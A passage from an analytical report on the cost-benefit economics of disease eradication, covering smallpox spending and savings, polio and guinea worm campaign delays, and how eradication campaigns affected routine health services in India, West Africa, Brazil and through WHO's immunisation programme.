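| $0.3 billion | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| $3 billion | 24% | 40% | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 81% | Never pays | Never pays |

"Never pays" means that the campaign would lose money even if success were certain.

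A planner has to guess p, and the historical record is discouraging. Henderson and Klepac count one success among the seven worldwide eradication programmes launched by 2013. The programmes against polio and guinea worm were still running, so one of the five finished programmes had succeeded. If p is one in five, a $0.3 billion campaign would pay for itself even if it took 40 years, but a $3 billion campaign would not, even if it took ten.

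The formula also leaves out opportunity cost, what the same money would have achieved in its best alternative use. If each dollar spent on clinics produces health worth $10, spending $0.3 billion on a campaign means forgoing $3 billion of benefits, and the chance of success needed to justify the campaign rises from 2.4 to 24 per cent. The two camps disagree partly about the value of the health that a dollar spent on clinics produces, which nobody had measured when WHO chose to eradicate smallpox.

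Ordinary control might also have reduced the burden without a campaign. Birn points out that smallpox had been declining for decades by the 1960s, thanks to national vaccination. If the burden in the example would have shrunk by 5 per cent a year anyway, the campaign needs an 8 or 9 per cent chance of success to pay for itself. This weakens the case for eradication only slightly.

The formula also leaves out the benefit to people a campaign protects before it finishes, or even if it never finishes. The malaria campaign saved many lives although it failed, but its failure also made donors wary of later campaigns.

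### What smallpox cost and saved

*Lessons and Benefits* puts international spending on smallpox eradication from 1967 to 1979 at $97,969,737 and the endemic countries' own spending at about $200 million, a total of roughly $298 million, or $23 million a year. Birn quotes $313 million. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, gives the likely reason for the gap. WHO's final report of 1980 included some gifts made before 1967, and some cash and vaccine that donors had pledged but delivered only after 1979. The official history left these out and corrected other entries, so $298 million is the better figure for 1967 to 1979.

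The $15 million gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the rest of the total. The historians estimated the endemic countries' share from the accounts of Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and less complete data from elsewhere. They valued donated vaccine at the donors' stated prices, which averaged $17 per 1,000 doses, although vaccine cost $30 to $40 per 1,000 doses to make in industrialised countries. In 1966 WHO's Director-General forecast that the programme would need $48.5 million in international money, about half of what donors and WHO eventually spent.

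Against this, the historians set what smallpox cost the world in a single year:

| Yearly cost of smallpox, late 1960s | $ million |
|---|---|
| Vaccination in developing countries | 50 |
| Care of patients in developing countries | More than 20 |
| Production lost through deaths in developing countries | More than 1,000 |
| Vaccination, border checks and lost work in industrialised countries | 350 |

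The total of "more than" $1,350 million is rounded down. Most of it is lost production, the least certain item. That figure comes from an Indian study that valued each death at about $825, the amount the person would have produced over a lifetime beyond their own consumption. The estimate for industrialised countries is also rough, because only the United States had studied its costs in detail.

Even so, smallpox eradication passes the test easily. The disease cost $1.35 billion a year, and the campaign cost $298 million over 13 years. At 5 per cent interest, the campaign needed about a 2 per cent chance of success to break even. Without lost production, the burden falls to $420 million a year and the required chance rises to about 7 per cent. The true figures were lower, since the endemic countries would have spent much of their $200 million share on smallpox control anyway.

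Opportunity cost does not reverse this result. If WHO had thought in 1967 that the campaign had an even chance of success, the money would have had to produce benefits worth about 24 times its cost elsewhere to be better spent, or seven or eight times if lost production is left out. Some health spending may well have done that. But smallpox eradication also compares well on cost per death averted, the measure that supporters of selective care preferred. Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, so the entire campaign cost $150 to $200 for each death in that year alone. Walsh and Warren forecast $200 to $250 per death averted for their package, which would have needed funding again every year.

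### Who paid and who gained

Endemic countries paid about two-thirds of the cost of eradicating smallpox, but industrialised countries made most of the cash savings. They had been spending about $350 million a year to protect themselves from the disease, more than three times what international contributors spent on the programme in 13 years.

The United States gained most visibly from smallpox eradication. In 1968 it spent $92.8 million on 14.2 million vaccinations, about $6.50 each, when a vaccination in a developing country cost about 10 cents. Complications put 238 people in hospital and killed nine, although the country no longer had smallpox. Including lost work and port delays, the yearly cost was $150 million. The official history repeats a 1985 calculation that the United States recovers its entire contribution every 26 days. The history's own tables, which record American gifts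 of $25 million and savings at 1968 prices, give a figure closer to two months. Inflation had raised the yearly saving by 1985, which may explain the difference.

For the endemic countries, the result depends on whether one counts the lives saved. Their health ministries saved the cost of vaccination and treatment, at most $70 million a year for all developing countries together. The Center for Global Development's case study *Eradicating Smallpox* puts the endemic countries' actual vaccination spending at only about $10 million a year. If the savings were between $30 million and $70 million a year, a $200 million campaign needed a chance of success between 27 and 63 per cent to pay for itself out of health budgets. An endemic country's finance minister could reasonably have hesitated. Once the lives saved are included, even at $825 each, the required chance falls to about 2 per cent. Poor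 countries gained a great deal, but mostly in lives saved, and much less in money that a ministry could spend on something else.

Birn therefore calls the usual cost-benefit comparison unfair. She is right that it leaves out who paid and who saved the money. Her objection is a good argument for making rich countries pay more of a campaign's cost, but a weaker argument against running the campaign.

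Mahler thought the savings created an obligation, and wrote in his report on 1978 and 1979 that the success story would be complete only if governments decided to "plough back the money they have saved" into other work for world health. He returned to the idea repeatedly, and when member states fell behind on their payments to WHO, he reminded them that eradication had already repaid more than they had contributed since 1948.

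Governments did not respond as he hoped. Birn finds no new commitment to WHO or to world health, and notes that development aid stagnated through the 1980s. Total aid cannot show what any one government did with its savings. But much of the money was never in a budget that a minister could redirect, and workers and shipping companies kept those savings without noticing them. Smallpox cost the United States $150 million each year, of which about $42 million was missed work because of vaccination and its after-effects, and another $14.5 million went on border checks and delays to ships.

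### Why the last cases cost the most

The number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. International spending dipped to $5 million in 1973, then rose to $13.3 million in 1975, more than doubling even when adjusted for inflation. Just over half of all international spending came from 1974 onwards, or somewhat less than half when adjusted for inflation. This included $11.4 million in 1978 and 1979, after the last natural case, mostly to prove that the disease had gone.

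A campaign cannot shrink its search as fast as the disease shrinks. In India, reports from health centres arrived too late or not at all, so 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village, and eventually every house, for smallpox cases. They had to search places without smallpox too, because nobody could know beforehand which places those were. The remaining places also tend to be the hardest, because the campaign has already succeeded in the easier ones. WHO's spending in India rose from $370,000 in 1973 to $2.1 million in 1974, and the Indian government's rose from $3.69 million to $4.55 million, according to a case study from the Harvard School of Public Health (2025).

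The same case study shows how far smallpox could spread from one place. In April 1974 investigators traced outbreaks in parts of India that had been free of smallpox to Jamshedpur, a steel town in southern Bihar. Its railway station attracted beggars and people looking for work. The area had 15 separate health units, and nobody was clearly responsible for reporting cases among people passing through. The epidemic at the station caused about 300 further outbreaks and 2,000 cases in 11 Indian states and Nepal. One traveller to Bilaspur district started a chain of 464 more cases, 76 of them fatal. William Foege, an American epidemiologist who helped lead the campaign in India, recalled thinking that "if we lost there, we lost everywhere." India then had well over half of the world's cases.

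The economist Scott Barrett describes eradication as a weakest-link problem, in which the result depends on the country that does least. Most public goods do not work like this. A country that cuts its air pollution benefits even if its neighbour does not, but Uruguay had to keep vaccinating against smallpox because Brazil still had the disease. If each of the 31 endemic countries had a 95 per cent chance of eliminating smallpox, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 20 per cent. At 98 per cent each, it would be 53 per cent.

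Success in one country could also be temporary. Bangladesh stopped smallpox transmission in 1970, but the disease returned in 1972 with refugees coming home after the war of independence. Travellers from South Africa brought the virus to Botswana, causing an epidemic, and refugees from the war in Ethiopia reinfected Somalia. The longer smallpox survived anywhere, the more chances it had to return, so slow progress made eradication more expensive and less likely to succeed.

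The countries with the most to gain should therefore have been eager to pay for eradication in the last countries with smallpox, especially in Ethiopia, which had the mild form of the disease and little reason of its own to make eradication a priority. The United States did pay nearly $2 million for helicopters there and later gave WHO another $3 million for the Ethiopian programme.

Most governments held back, however, since each would benefit from eradication whether or not it contributed. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, Henderson wrote that he could not fund its programme beyond April or May. "One would have expected all sorts of support at this time", he added, "but we are simply not getting it." The United States, Sweden and the Soviet Union provided about three-quarters of the gifts recorded between 1967 and 1979. Staff had to make personal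 appeals, often repeatedly, for each contribution.

### Polio

In 1988 the World Health Assembly decided to eradicate polio by 2000. Henderson calls the decision emotional rather than rational and says it had no plan or budget. Polio did not rank among the top 20 or 25 health problems of most developing countries, so supporters of eradication proposed that rich countries pay most of the extra cost.

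The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, has come very close to eradicating polio. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan and other countries in the Eastern Mediterranean region* (Mbaeyi, Kishore and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 350,000 paralytic cases in 1988 and 12 cases of wild polio in 2023. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus no longer exist, and the third, type 1, is endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

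But the virus has persisted in those two countries, and cases have risen again since 2023. Pakistan had 31 wild cases in 2025 and Afghanistan had 21 (GPEI, *Polio This Week*, 2026). In February 2026, WHO's Director-General told the Executive Board that cases were declining, though progress was fragile (Bukhari, *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*, 2026). Pakistan's cases did fall, to 11 by 1 December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026), but Afghanistan's more than doubled, reaching 42 by 23 October (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026) and 50 two weeks later (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026). Together the two countries had at least 61 cases by the start of December, compared with 52 in all of 2025.

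Polio can spread from Afghanistan to Pakistan and back. Afghan health officials blame their outbreak on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. In Pakistan's Khyber district, the viruses from the first three cases of 2026 were genetically related to those in Afghanistan. Mbaeyi and colleagues summarise a survey in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province that includes Khyber, where organisational failures accounted for three times as many missed children as refusals by families.

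The polio campaign has missed every deadline. GPEI extended the original target of 2000 by three years at a time, announcing extensions in 2000, 2004, 2007 and 2010. In 2013 it began a fifth intensified effort, hoping to stop wild polio by the end of 2015. The campaign is now in its 38th year. Birn reports that it had cost almost $10 billion by 2010, more than thirty times the cost of the whole smallpox programme, without adjusting for inflation.

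Delay has weakened the economic case for polio eradication as much as the campaign's cost has. If governments and donors spent the $10 billion evenly over the 22 years to 2010, it was worth about $6 billion in 1988 at 5 per cent interest. If polio had ended in 2000, savings of about $0.5 billion a year would have justified that sum. If it ends in 2030, savings would have to be about $2.3 billion a year, even ignoring everything spent since 2010.

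This calculation is too harsh in one respect, because it leaves out the very large number of children the campaign has already saved from paralysis. But a fair comparison would subtract those whom routine vaccination would have protected anyway, and Henderson notes that cases were already falling rapidly in Latin America and other developing regions before 1988. Most of the benefits of fighting polio so far have come from very good control and did not depend on reaching zero.

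The main benefit of eradication, being able to stop vaccinating, is also smaller for polio than it was for smallpox. The cheap oral vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Where few children are immune, that virus can keep spreading and regain its ability to paralyse. By late November 2026, South Sudan had recorded 27 cases of this vaccine-derived polio that year, and Somalia had recorded six. Before they can stop, countries therefore have to eliminate the vaccine viruses as well as the wild ones, which means withdrawing the oral vaccine without letting immunity fall too far.

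In 2016 countries removed type 2 from the oral polio vaccine at the same time. Later, in 12 high-risk areas of Pakistan, fewer than half of the people tested were immune to type 2, compared with more than 90 per cent for the other two types. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus followed in countries with weak immunisation. Mbaeyi and colleagues report that injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, reduced this risk where coverage was high. But in 2013 Henderson put its price at at least 20 times that of the oral vaccine, and health workers have to inject it. If countries replace the oral vaccine with the injected one, the world will not save the full cost of polio vaccination when the wild virus disappears.

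Supporters of the campaign reply that the money already spent is gone, so only the remaining cost should count. In the earlier example, with a burden of $1 billion a year, a three-year final push costing $3 billion pays for itself if its chance of success is above 17 per cent. Stopping would also let the virus spread out of its last two countries. This reasoning is correct, but planners could use it at every missed deadline, and each time they underestimated how long the work would take. After five such forecasts, they should assume a longer T and a lower p than their plan does. Henderson adds a political reason why campaigns continue. A country can scale down a control programme without much effect on others, but eradication is a worldwide commitment from which "it is problematic for countries to withdraw", and the penalty for failure appears to grow with every dollar invested.

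### Guinea worm

The campaign against guinea worm, a parasite that people swallow in drinking water, has also overrun its schedule. The Carter Center, a charity in Atlanta, has led it since 1986, and the World Health Assembly endorsed it in 1991. In 2013, Henderson described the campaign as progressing well, though it was in its 27th year and 13 years past its target date. He named civil disorder as the major obstacle, but this was the only eradication campaign then under way that he expected to succeed.

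Delay does less damage to the Guinea worm campaign because its methods protect people immediately, whether or not the worm is ever eradicated. Villagers learn to filter their water and report cases early, and the programme helped to speed up UNICEF's drilling of wells in many places. The wells also protect people from other diseases. But eradication will save governments less, because there is no vaccination programme to close and people will still need clean water. Governments will be able to stop only the special work of searching for cases and handing out filters.

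## What smallpox eradication took from health services and what it left

Cost-benefit calculations for smallpox eradication compare what governments spent with the money and lives saved. They leave out what happened to other patients while health workers searched for smallpox, and what those workers did with their new skills afterwards. Critics say the campaign drained other health services, while its veterans say it left those services stronger.

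In testable form, the drain claim is that other health services did worse during the campaign than they would have without it. The lasting-capacity claim is that the campaign produced trained staff, methods or institutions that the country would not otherwise have had and that served other purposes after the campaign ended.

Both claims depend on how the same country would have fared without the campaign, which nobody could observe. Suppose a district's clinics treated 100 patients a day before the campaign and 90 during it. If a budget cut would have reduced the number to 85 anyway, the campaign helped the clinics. If the number would otherwise have grown to 110, the campaign reduced it by 20, twice the observed fall. A disease surveillance office that opened in 1972 is a legacy of smallpox eradication only if the ministry would not otherwise have opened one. The best evidence would come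 from similar districts with and without a campaign, but smallpox teams went wherever the disease was and seldom recorded how other services were doing beforehand.

Smallpox eradication could both weaken and strengthen health services in the same country. For example, a health centre might have lost its nurse to the smallpox searches of 1974 but reported measles more promptly in 1976 because of what she learned during them.

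### What the critics measured

Birn collects critics' objections to eradication campaigns of every kind. Critics say the campaigns put worldwide aims ahead of local needs, take large sums from poor countries, and strengthen a narrow technical approach that does little for health as a whole. They say campaigns ignore the social causes that many diseases share and miss chances to treat other illnesses. Campaigns may also bypass health systems and leave clinics to deteriorate, and if officials use force, people may come to distrust public health work in general. They also argue that most diseases are poor candidates for eradication.

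Some of these points rest on firm evidence. The endemic countries paid most of the cost of smallpox eradication. In the Rockefeller Foundation's hookworm campaigns of the 1910s and 1920s, officers had to disregard other, often far more serious conditions to meet their treatment targets. Historians have also documented the use of force in the smallpox campaign in South Asia. The rest of the list is mostly argument, including Birn's unquantified claim about displaced spending. A country's spending on the campaign is only an upper limit on the money it could have moved from elsewhere, since much of that money was already going to smallpox control.

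### India and Bangladesh

The campaign demanded the most from health workers during the house-to-house searches in South Asia, which began in late 1973. If each of India's 130,000 searchers spent a week on one search, that search took about 2,500 years of working time away from their usual jobs.

Some smallpox workers had no other health job to leave. *Multifaceted contributions*, Bhattacharya's study of health workers in India, describes short-term workers hired from the communities the campaign was trying to reach. David Sencer, who directed the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) during the campaign, puts the whole Indian workforce at more than 250,000 in a foreword to Foege's *House on Fire* (2011). The larger the share of temporary recruits, the less the clinics lost. Given the scale of the searches, they very likely took some staff time from other health services in India between 1973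 and 1975. The size of that loss is unknown, because the number of searchers does not show how many births or malaria patients went unattended.

In Bangladesh, vaccinators worked in the middle of a cholera epidemic and could do nothing about it, which frustrated the people they visited. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of what malaria programmes can learn from smallpox, gives this as an example of a narrow focus that proved counterproductive. It is good evidence of a missed opportunity, but it shows that the campaign took resources from health services only if the vaccinators would otherwise have been treating cholera. As smallpox became rare, managers gave surveillance workers other tasks, including surveys of access to clean water, vitamin A, family planning and child deaths. The surveys kept the staff busy and produced useful information but provided no treatment.

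The use of force is the better documented harm. A mass campaign could do well by vaccinating 80 per cent of a population, but containment required vaccinating everyone around a case, because one unprotected household might keep the outbreak going. Vaccinators therefore had a strong reason to insist when a family in an infected village refused. In *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, Bhattacharya finds that officials sometimes used force, but that this was the exception. WHO staff feared a violent backlash if they acted alone, so they planned forcible vaccination with politicians, police, soldiers and paramilitary units. Nearly everyone involved played down these links afterwards. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* agrees that coercion was not common. It cites the historian Paul Greenough's example of health officials coming with police to a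 tribal villager's house in Bihar in 1975.

Greenough also found that American doctors working for WHO had intimidated local health officials. He suggested that such episodes may have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns. Whether or not he is right, officials wronged the people they vaccinated by force. But the loss of trust would support the claim that eradication drained health services only if it kept people away from other services.

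India's government was also running a violent and coercive family planning campaign in those years. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* presents that campaign as background to the resistance that the smallpox worker Chandrakant Pandav often met in villages. The campaign may therefore have caused distrust that looks like a result of smallpox eradication, and that distrust may have hindered the smallpox teams themselves. Bhattacharya worked from unpublished official correspondence, which can show that officials used force but not how many parents later refused a vaccine because of it. Lasting damage to trust in India is plausible but has not been measured. A researcher could try to separate the effects of the two campaigns by comparing later vaccination rates in villages where smallpox teams had used force with rates in similar villages where they had not.

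The case for lasting capacity in India is no better supported. Sencer writes that many public health professionals valued the campaign almost as much for its demonstration of good management as for ending the disease. He says supervision, delegation and accountability had become real practices from the remotest villages to the largest cities. *Lessons and Benefits* adds that many thousands of health workers in the endemic countries learned to run vaccination programmes and investigate outbreaks, and that smallpox staff often gave them the only field supervision they received. A substantial number later rose to senior posts, where they used methods from the campaign such as sample surveys and cards that help villagers recognise a disease. Sencer's agency had sent staff to the campaign, and people who had led the campaign wrote *Lessons and Benefits*, so they were in a position to know. But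 neither source counts these workers or compares them with health workers who had not taken part.

Neither judgement necessarily applies to the rest of the region. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, a study of Bhutan, points out that Bhutan, Nepal and Sri Lanka had rather different experiences from India and Bangladesh, where most of the virus was.

### West and Central Africa

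The programme in West and Central Africa is the best test of both claims because it targeted smallpox, which vaccinators could eliminate, and measles, which they could not. It began as a measles project. In 1961 American researchers showed that a new measles vaccine was safe for children in Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), and the country's mobile health teams then vaccinated more than 730,000 children within five months. Reported cases stayed low for two years. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) offered similar campaigns to six other countries, starting in 1964.

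Most of these countries were former French colonies, which relied for much of their disease control on mobile teams that went from village to village, vaccinating people and working against sleeping sickness, yaws and leprosy. According to *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of the official smallpox history, most governments could not afford to run the measles campaign alongside this work, so they curtailed or stopped the teams' ordinary activities. This is the clearest case in this history of a campaign taking resources from other health services, though the chapter does not estimate the effect on patients. The cause was the measles campaigns, which came before smallpox eradication.

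Henderson, who was then at the CDC, thought the measles campaigns were bad policy even where they ran well. Nearly all measles cases in Africa were in young children, so within three or four years of a campaign, births would produce a new group of susceptible children. Governments would then have to keep buying a vaccine that cost more than $1 a dose, when few could afford yellow fever vaccine at a tenth of the price. The CDC proposed dropping the project, but USAID refused. The CDC then suggested adding smallpox, which might be eliminated for good with a vaccine that cost two cents a dose. Henderson told Hochman and Palmer, in *Smallpox eradication and Brazil*, that he had expected USAID to reject his $35 million proposal and had hoped only to gain time. But President Johnson's administration approved it because it wanted something to announce for the United Nations' International Cooperation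 Year.

The joint programme began in 1967 and eventually covered 20 countries. In five of them, Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Congo and Gabon, the CDC had expected to set up special vaccination teams. The governments and their regional health organisation instead gave the work to the existing mobile teams, and used the American vehicles and equipment to strengthen them. A typical team in Chad had 12 nurses, who gave three vaccines, examined everyone for leprosy and sleeping sickness, and prescribed treatment. In Mauritania, where the mobile service had declined sharply after most of its senior staff left in 1962, the government used the programme to rebuild the service and insisted on adding tuberculosis vaccine. The campaign probably took little from general health services in these countries, because largely the same people staffed both.

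In early 1971, four American doctors evaluated the programme for USAID. In *Evaluation of Smallpox Eradication and Measles Control Program*, Buck, Dyar and colleagues (1971) reported that they had looked specifically for neglect of other health work serious enough to increase illness and deaths, and had found none. They could have missed it, because they relied on interviews and the programme's own reports and, as they noted, nobody had collected adequate figures before the programme began. They did find that outbreaks of yellow fever in 1969–70 and cholera in 1970–71 took vaccinators away from smallpox and measles work. In ten countries, health workers used the programme's jet injectors, which vaccinate without a needle, for emergency cholera vaccination.

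The programme eliminated smallpox from the region by 1970, but its results against measles varied. *Immunization Programs* (1993), a review of African child health programmes by the US National Research Council, cites Foege's finding that measles cases in ten of the countries fell by 54 per cent in the year after vaccination began. In The Gambia, vaccinators reached 96 per cent of young children, and the country had only 16 cases across 1969 and 1970. In Niger, Buck and colleagues saw little change. They blamed heat, which spoils measles vaccine, and the long gaps between visits. The CDC tested 150 samples that field staff suspected had become too warm and found 29 useless. Teams had to return at least once a year to vaccinate new infants, but in most rural areas they came every two or three years.

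The programme also put smallpox ahead of measles. In 1969 its director, Millar, wrote in *Measles Control in Africa*, a paper for American public health specialists, that the demands of smallpox had "properly preempted" those of measles. He had good reason, since delaying smallpox work risked reinfecting countries that had already eliminated the disease, but measles killed far more of the region's children.

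Henderson's prediction about measles largely came true. The National Research Council found that the campaigns of the late 1960s did not lead to continuous vaccination on a large scale, and that coverage fell as problems emerged and effort slackened. Senegal's experience suggests that the end of outside support was not the only cause. Reported measles cases there were 35 per cent lower in 1967–1971 than in 1963–1966. In 1972–1978 they returned to high levels, as did the share of child deaths due to measles in two closely studied rural areas. Yet Senegal had reported measles coverage above about 75 per cent for most of that period. Either the reports overstated coverage or much of the vaccine did not work. In one rural area of Senegal, vaccine given in a national campaign in 1986–1987 failed five times as often as the same vaccine had in a clinical trial there. Money would not have kept measles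 down without better refrigeration and supervision.

The lapse probably led to many deaths. Buck and colleagues had wondered how many of the children saved from measles would soon die of something else. Critics of selective care concluded from the Kasongo project in Zaire that such children did soon die of other causes. The National Research Council reviewed the Kasongo figures and disagreed. Deaths between the ages of 7 and 35 months fell from 95 to 48 per 1,000 where the project vaccinated and from 80 to 69 where it did not. The difference could have been due to chance, but the data did not support the idea that the gains disappeared later. In a district of Guinea-Bissau, deaths among children aged 6 to 35 months fell from 127 to 47 per 1,000 in the year after a measles campaign.

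*Effectiveness of Follow-Up Mass Vaccination Campaigns Against Measles and Rubella*, a study of 2024 and 2025, reports that West Africa still has measles outbreaks every two to five years.

For lasting capacity, the programme's training figures look impressive at first. It trained 3,397 people, including 2,261 vaccinators and 321 supervisors. But an American operations officer ran the logistics in most countries, and the programme had started without any plan for handing over to national staff. Buck and colleagues found very different degrees of readiness:

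| Country | Position in early 1971 |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | A national disease surveillance unit and eight state units under specially trained epidemiologists |
| Ghana | A national surveillance unit with local branches, and a sharp rise in vaccinations of all kinds |
| Cameroon | Two capable officers ready to take over from the Americans, but without suitable posts in the health ministry |
| Niger | Two officers appointed to take over, one of whom was using the post to advance a different career |
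| Chad, Senegal, Upper Volta | No national counterpart to the American officer |

In Chad, an empty post did not necessarily mean that work would stop, because the older mobile service, still under French direction, regarded smallpox as one task among many and saw little need for a separate manager. In Nigeria and Ghana, the new units had already proved useful by reporting cholera promptly. These two countries have the strongest claim in the region to have gained capacity that served other diseases, although the evaluation took place while they were still receiving American support. Buck and colleagues expected some of the benefits to "evaporate" when that support ended, and warned that withdrawing all the operations officers at once would be catastrophic.

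The evaluators also cited the mobile teams of central Africa and Ghana as evidence of the programme's influence, but the official history shows that both had such teams before 1967. An evaluator who arrives at the end of a campaign, with no record of what existed at the start, can easily credit the campaign with what was already there.

A harder test came in 1976, when WHO needed proof that smallpox had not returned. *Western and Central Africa* reports that after only five years of operation the new reporting and preventive services "could not be fully institutionalized", and that the countries had to organise special programmes to gather the evidence. Certification required more than ordinary disease reporting because it meant proving that there were no cases at all, but a reporting system that had survived intact should still have supplied much of the proof. The admission is credible because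 it comes from the campaign's own leaders, who had good reason to want a better result.

### Brazil

Brazil offers the strongest evidence that smallpox eradication left something behind. Its health ministry had run separate vaccination programmes for smallpox, tuberculosis, yellow fever and other diseases. In 1973, as the smallpox programme ended, the government created a single National Immunization Programme. *The Trajectory of Brazilian Immunization Program between 1980 and 2018* reports that a 1975 law gave it a permanent basis, together with a national system of epidemiological surveillance. Brazil was still under military rule, and infant mortality from diarrhoea and vaccine-preventable diseases was high.

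The link with smallpox is clearest in surveillance. Until the late 1960s, Brazil counted vaccinations and paid little attention to where cases occurred. Henderson told Hochman and Palmer that the state of Paraná changed this by appointing Ciro de Quadros, a young epidemiologist with one vehicle, a driver and a vaccinator. De Quadros's team collected weekly reports from health centres and hospitals and vaccinated around each outbreak. Smallpox was gone from the state in little more than six months, when the mass vaccination campaign there was only just beginning. De Quadros later led PAHO's immunisation work throughout the Americas. Henderson gave this account some forty years after the events, which vindicated a method he had struggled to persuade other governments to adopt. Even so, the 1975 law combined surveillance and vaccination, as de Quadros had done in Paraná.

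The new institutions lasted and took on other diseases. According to *Path of infectious diseases in Brazil in the last 50 years*, Brazil eliminated polio in 1989 and had almost no sustained measles transmission after 2001. The immunisation programme might have come about without the smallpox campaign, since several vaccines were available and Uruguay had long vaccinated through its ordinary services. But the campaign had just shown officials what vaccination could do in every state, and had left trained people who needed new work. It probably brought the programme forward and shaped its design, though the later progress against polio and measles also took decades of Brazilian money and effort. It is much less clear whether the campaign took resources from Brazil's clinics while it lasted, because accounts of it concentrate on what followed.

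Unlike much of West Africa, Brazil could pay for vaccines itself, and its government chose to turn a temporary campaign into a permanent service. In West Africa, USAID had supplied the vaccines and vehicles, and the measles work shrank when its support ended.

### The Expanded Programme on Immunization

The smallpox veterans' most important claim to a worldwide legacy is WHO's Expanded Programme on Immunization (EPI), which Henderson helped to start. The World Health Assembly created it in 1974, while smallpox teams were still working in Asia and Ethiopia, to protect every child against measles, diphtheria, whooping cough, tetanus, polio and tuberculosis. *The past, present, and future of immunization in the Americas* records Henderson's reasoning that vaccinators who could protect hundreds of African children from smallpox in a day could give them other vaccines too.

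The smallpox campaign inspired the Expanded Programme on Immunization (EPI) and gave it some of its leaders and several of its working methods, but very little of the delivery system it needed. Smallpox vaccine withstood heat, and a single dose at almost any age gave long protection, so a mobile team that came every two or three years could do much of the vaccination. EPI had to give infants several doses at set ages and keep most of its vaccines cold all the way to the village. That required a year-round service within reach of every mother, which the West African programme had failed to leave for measles.

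The early record of the Expanded Programme on Immunization (EPI) in Africa suggests that smallpox eradication did not leave a working vaccination service there. In 1982, eight years after its foundation, EPI estimated that about 18 per cent of African children had received measles vaccine. The starting point is uncertain, as other estimates put measles coverage in sub-Saharan Africa at 30 to 33 per cent in 1981. By 1991 coverage was 54 per cent for measles vaccine and 57 per cent for the third dose of DTP vaccine. Most of the growth came after 1985, by which time EPI had vaccines that tolerated heat better, new training for local staff, and money from UNICEF and other donors.

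EPI has nonetheless outlived the smallpox programme by almost half a century. *New approaches to measles eradication, with special reference to Africa* reports that 83 per cent of the world's children received a first dose of measles vaccine in 2023, slightly fewer than in 2019. WHO might have started a similar programme without the smallpox campaign, because the vaccines already existed and the Alma-Ata conference made immunisation an element of primary health care four years after EPI began. Smallpox eradication probably led WHO to start EPI sooner, and gave it staff who had already seen vaccination reach remote villages.

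## What studies of polio eradication measured

Researchers have much better data on how polio eradication affected clinics than on the effects of smallpox eradication. For smallpox, they have little more than memoirs, archives and one evaluation without a baseline. Many governments now run large household surveys every few years that record how many infants have had three doses of DTP vaccine. This figure, called DTP3 coverage, is a good measure of the effect on clinics because an infant must reach a health service three times to count. Most polio campaigns also give no DTP vaccine, so they can change the figure only by helping or hindering routine services.

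In 1988, supporters of polio eradication argued for it partly by promising that mass campaigns would bring attention and money to routine immunisation and primary health care.

### The Americas and the first field studies

The first large study covered the Americas, where polio eradication started earliest and went fastest. The Taylor Commission, which reported to PAHO in 1995, relied on interviews and concluded that polio work had strengthened health systems in the region. PAHO had led the campaign and published the report, so the commission was not fully independent. Closser, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012) point out in *Methods for evaluating the impact of vertical programs on health systems* that health systems in the Americas were already strong. Several of the commission's researchers warned in 1997 that their findings might not apply to African and Asian countries with weaker services.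 By then the worldwide programme had taken the Americas as its model.

Loevinsohn, Aylward and colleagues (2002), in *Impact of targeted programs on health systems*, reviewed two large field studies and three smaller reports that had been discussed at a WHO meeting in December 1999. One study covered Tanzania, Nepal and Laos, and another covered India. All five concluded that polio eradication and general health services could help each other, and that managers had made little use of this potential. Campaign teams had given out vitamin A as well as vaccine, and Laos had gained new health facilities. But campaigns disrupted the timing of family planning work in Nepal and clinics' normal activities in India.

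Loevinsohn and colleagues also found that funding for other vaccines had not fallen. This is evidence against the claim that eradication takes money from routine immunisation, but it does not cover health workers' time, and they conceded that "relatively little is known" about opportunity costs. They noted that the quantitative research had no credible figures from before the campaigns, no areas without polio work for comparison, and no way to separate the campaigns' effects from those of other health reforms. One of the reviewers, Bruce Aylward, was a leader of WHO's polio programme.

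Later studies in northern India reached different conclusions. *Performance and determinants of routine immunization coverage* (Weiss, Choudhary and Solomon, 2013) summarises two of them. Bonu and colleagues found in 2003 that more children were getting a first dose of routine vaccines, but no more than before were getting the second and third. This suggests that campaigns drew families to vaccination once but did not make the service better at bringing them back. In 2009 Yadav and colleagues reported that polio work had interrupted primary care.

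Weiss and his co-authors studied the state of Uttar Pradesh, where a project financed by the United States employed local women to visit about 500 households each and promote all childhood vaccines as well as polio drops. DTP coverage rose up to 2011, both in the project's areas and across the state, while polio work was intense enough to stop the virus. The researchers acknowledged that coverage might have risen even more without the polio campaigns. Project staff collected the 2011 data from 1,786 mothers. The study is good evidence that routine immunisation did not collapse, but it cannot show whether polio work helped.

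### Campaigns and coverage across countries

In 2011 the Gates Foundation, one of the main funders of polio eradication, commissioned the most ambitious study so far, led by the anthropologist Svea Closser. Her team expected a country's first campaigns to improve general services by bringing refrigerators, training and supervision, but expected many campaigns a year to do harm by using up health workers' time. *The impact of polio eradication on routine immunization and primary health care* (Closser, Cox and colleagues, 2014) reports the main results, and a long supplement with the same title (2012) gives the details.

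The statistical part of the study compared countries, and regions within four countries, using a model of the form

H₂ = f(H₁, M, I, C)

H₁ and H₂ are coverage at the start and end of a period, usually several years. M is the time since the first house-to-house polio campaign, I is the number of campaigns in the period, and C is other influences such as income, schooling, political violence and health spending. The researchers used DTP3 coverage as H for routine immunisation. For primary health care, they used the share of births with an attendant and, within countries, the share of pregnant women who had check-ups. They admitted that these were poor substitutes for primary health care as the Declaration of Alma-Ata defined it, but no better figures existed for enough countries.

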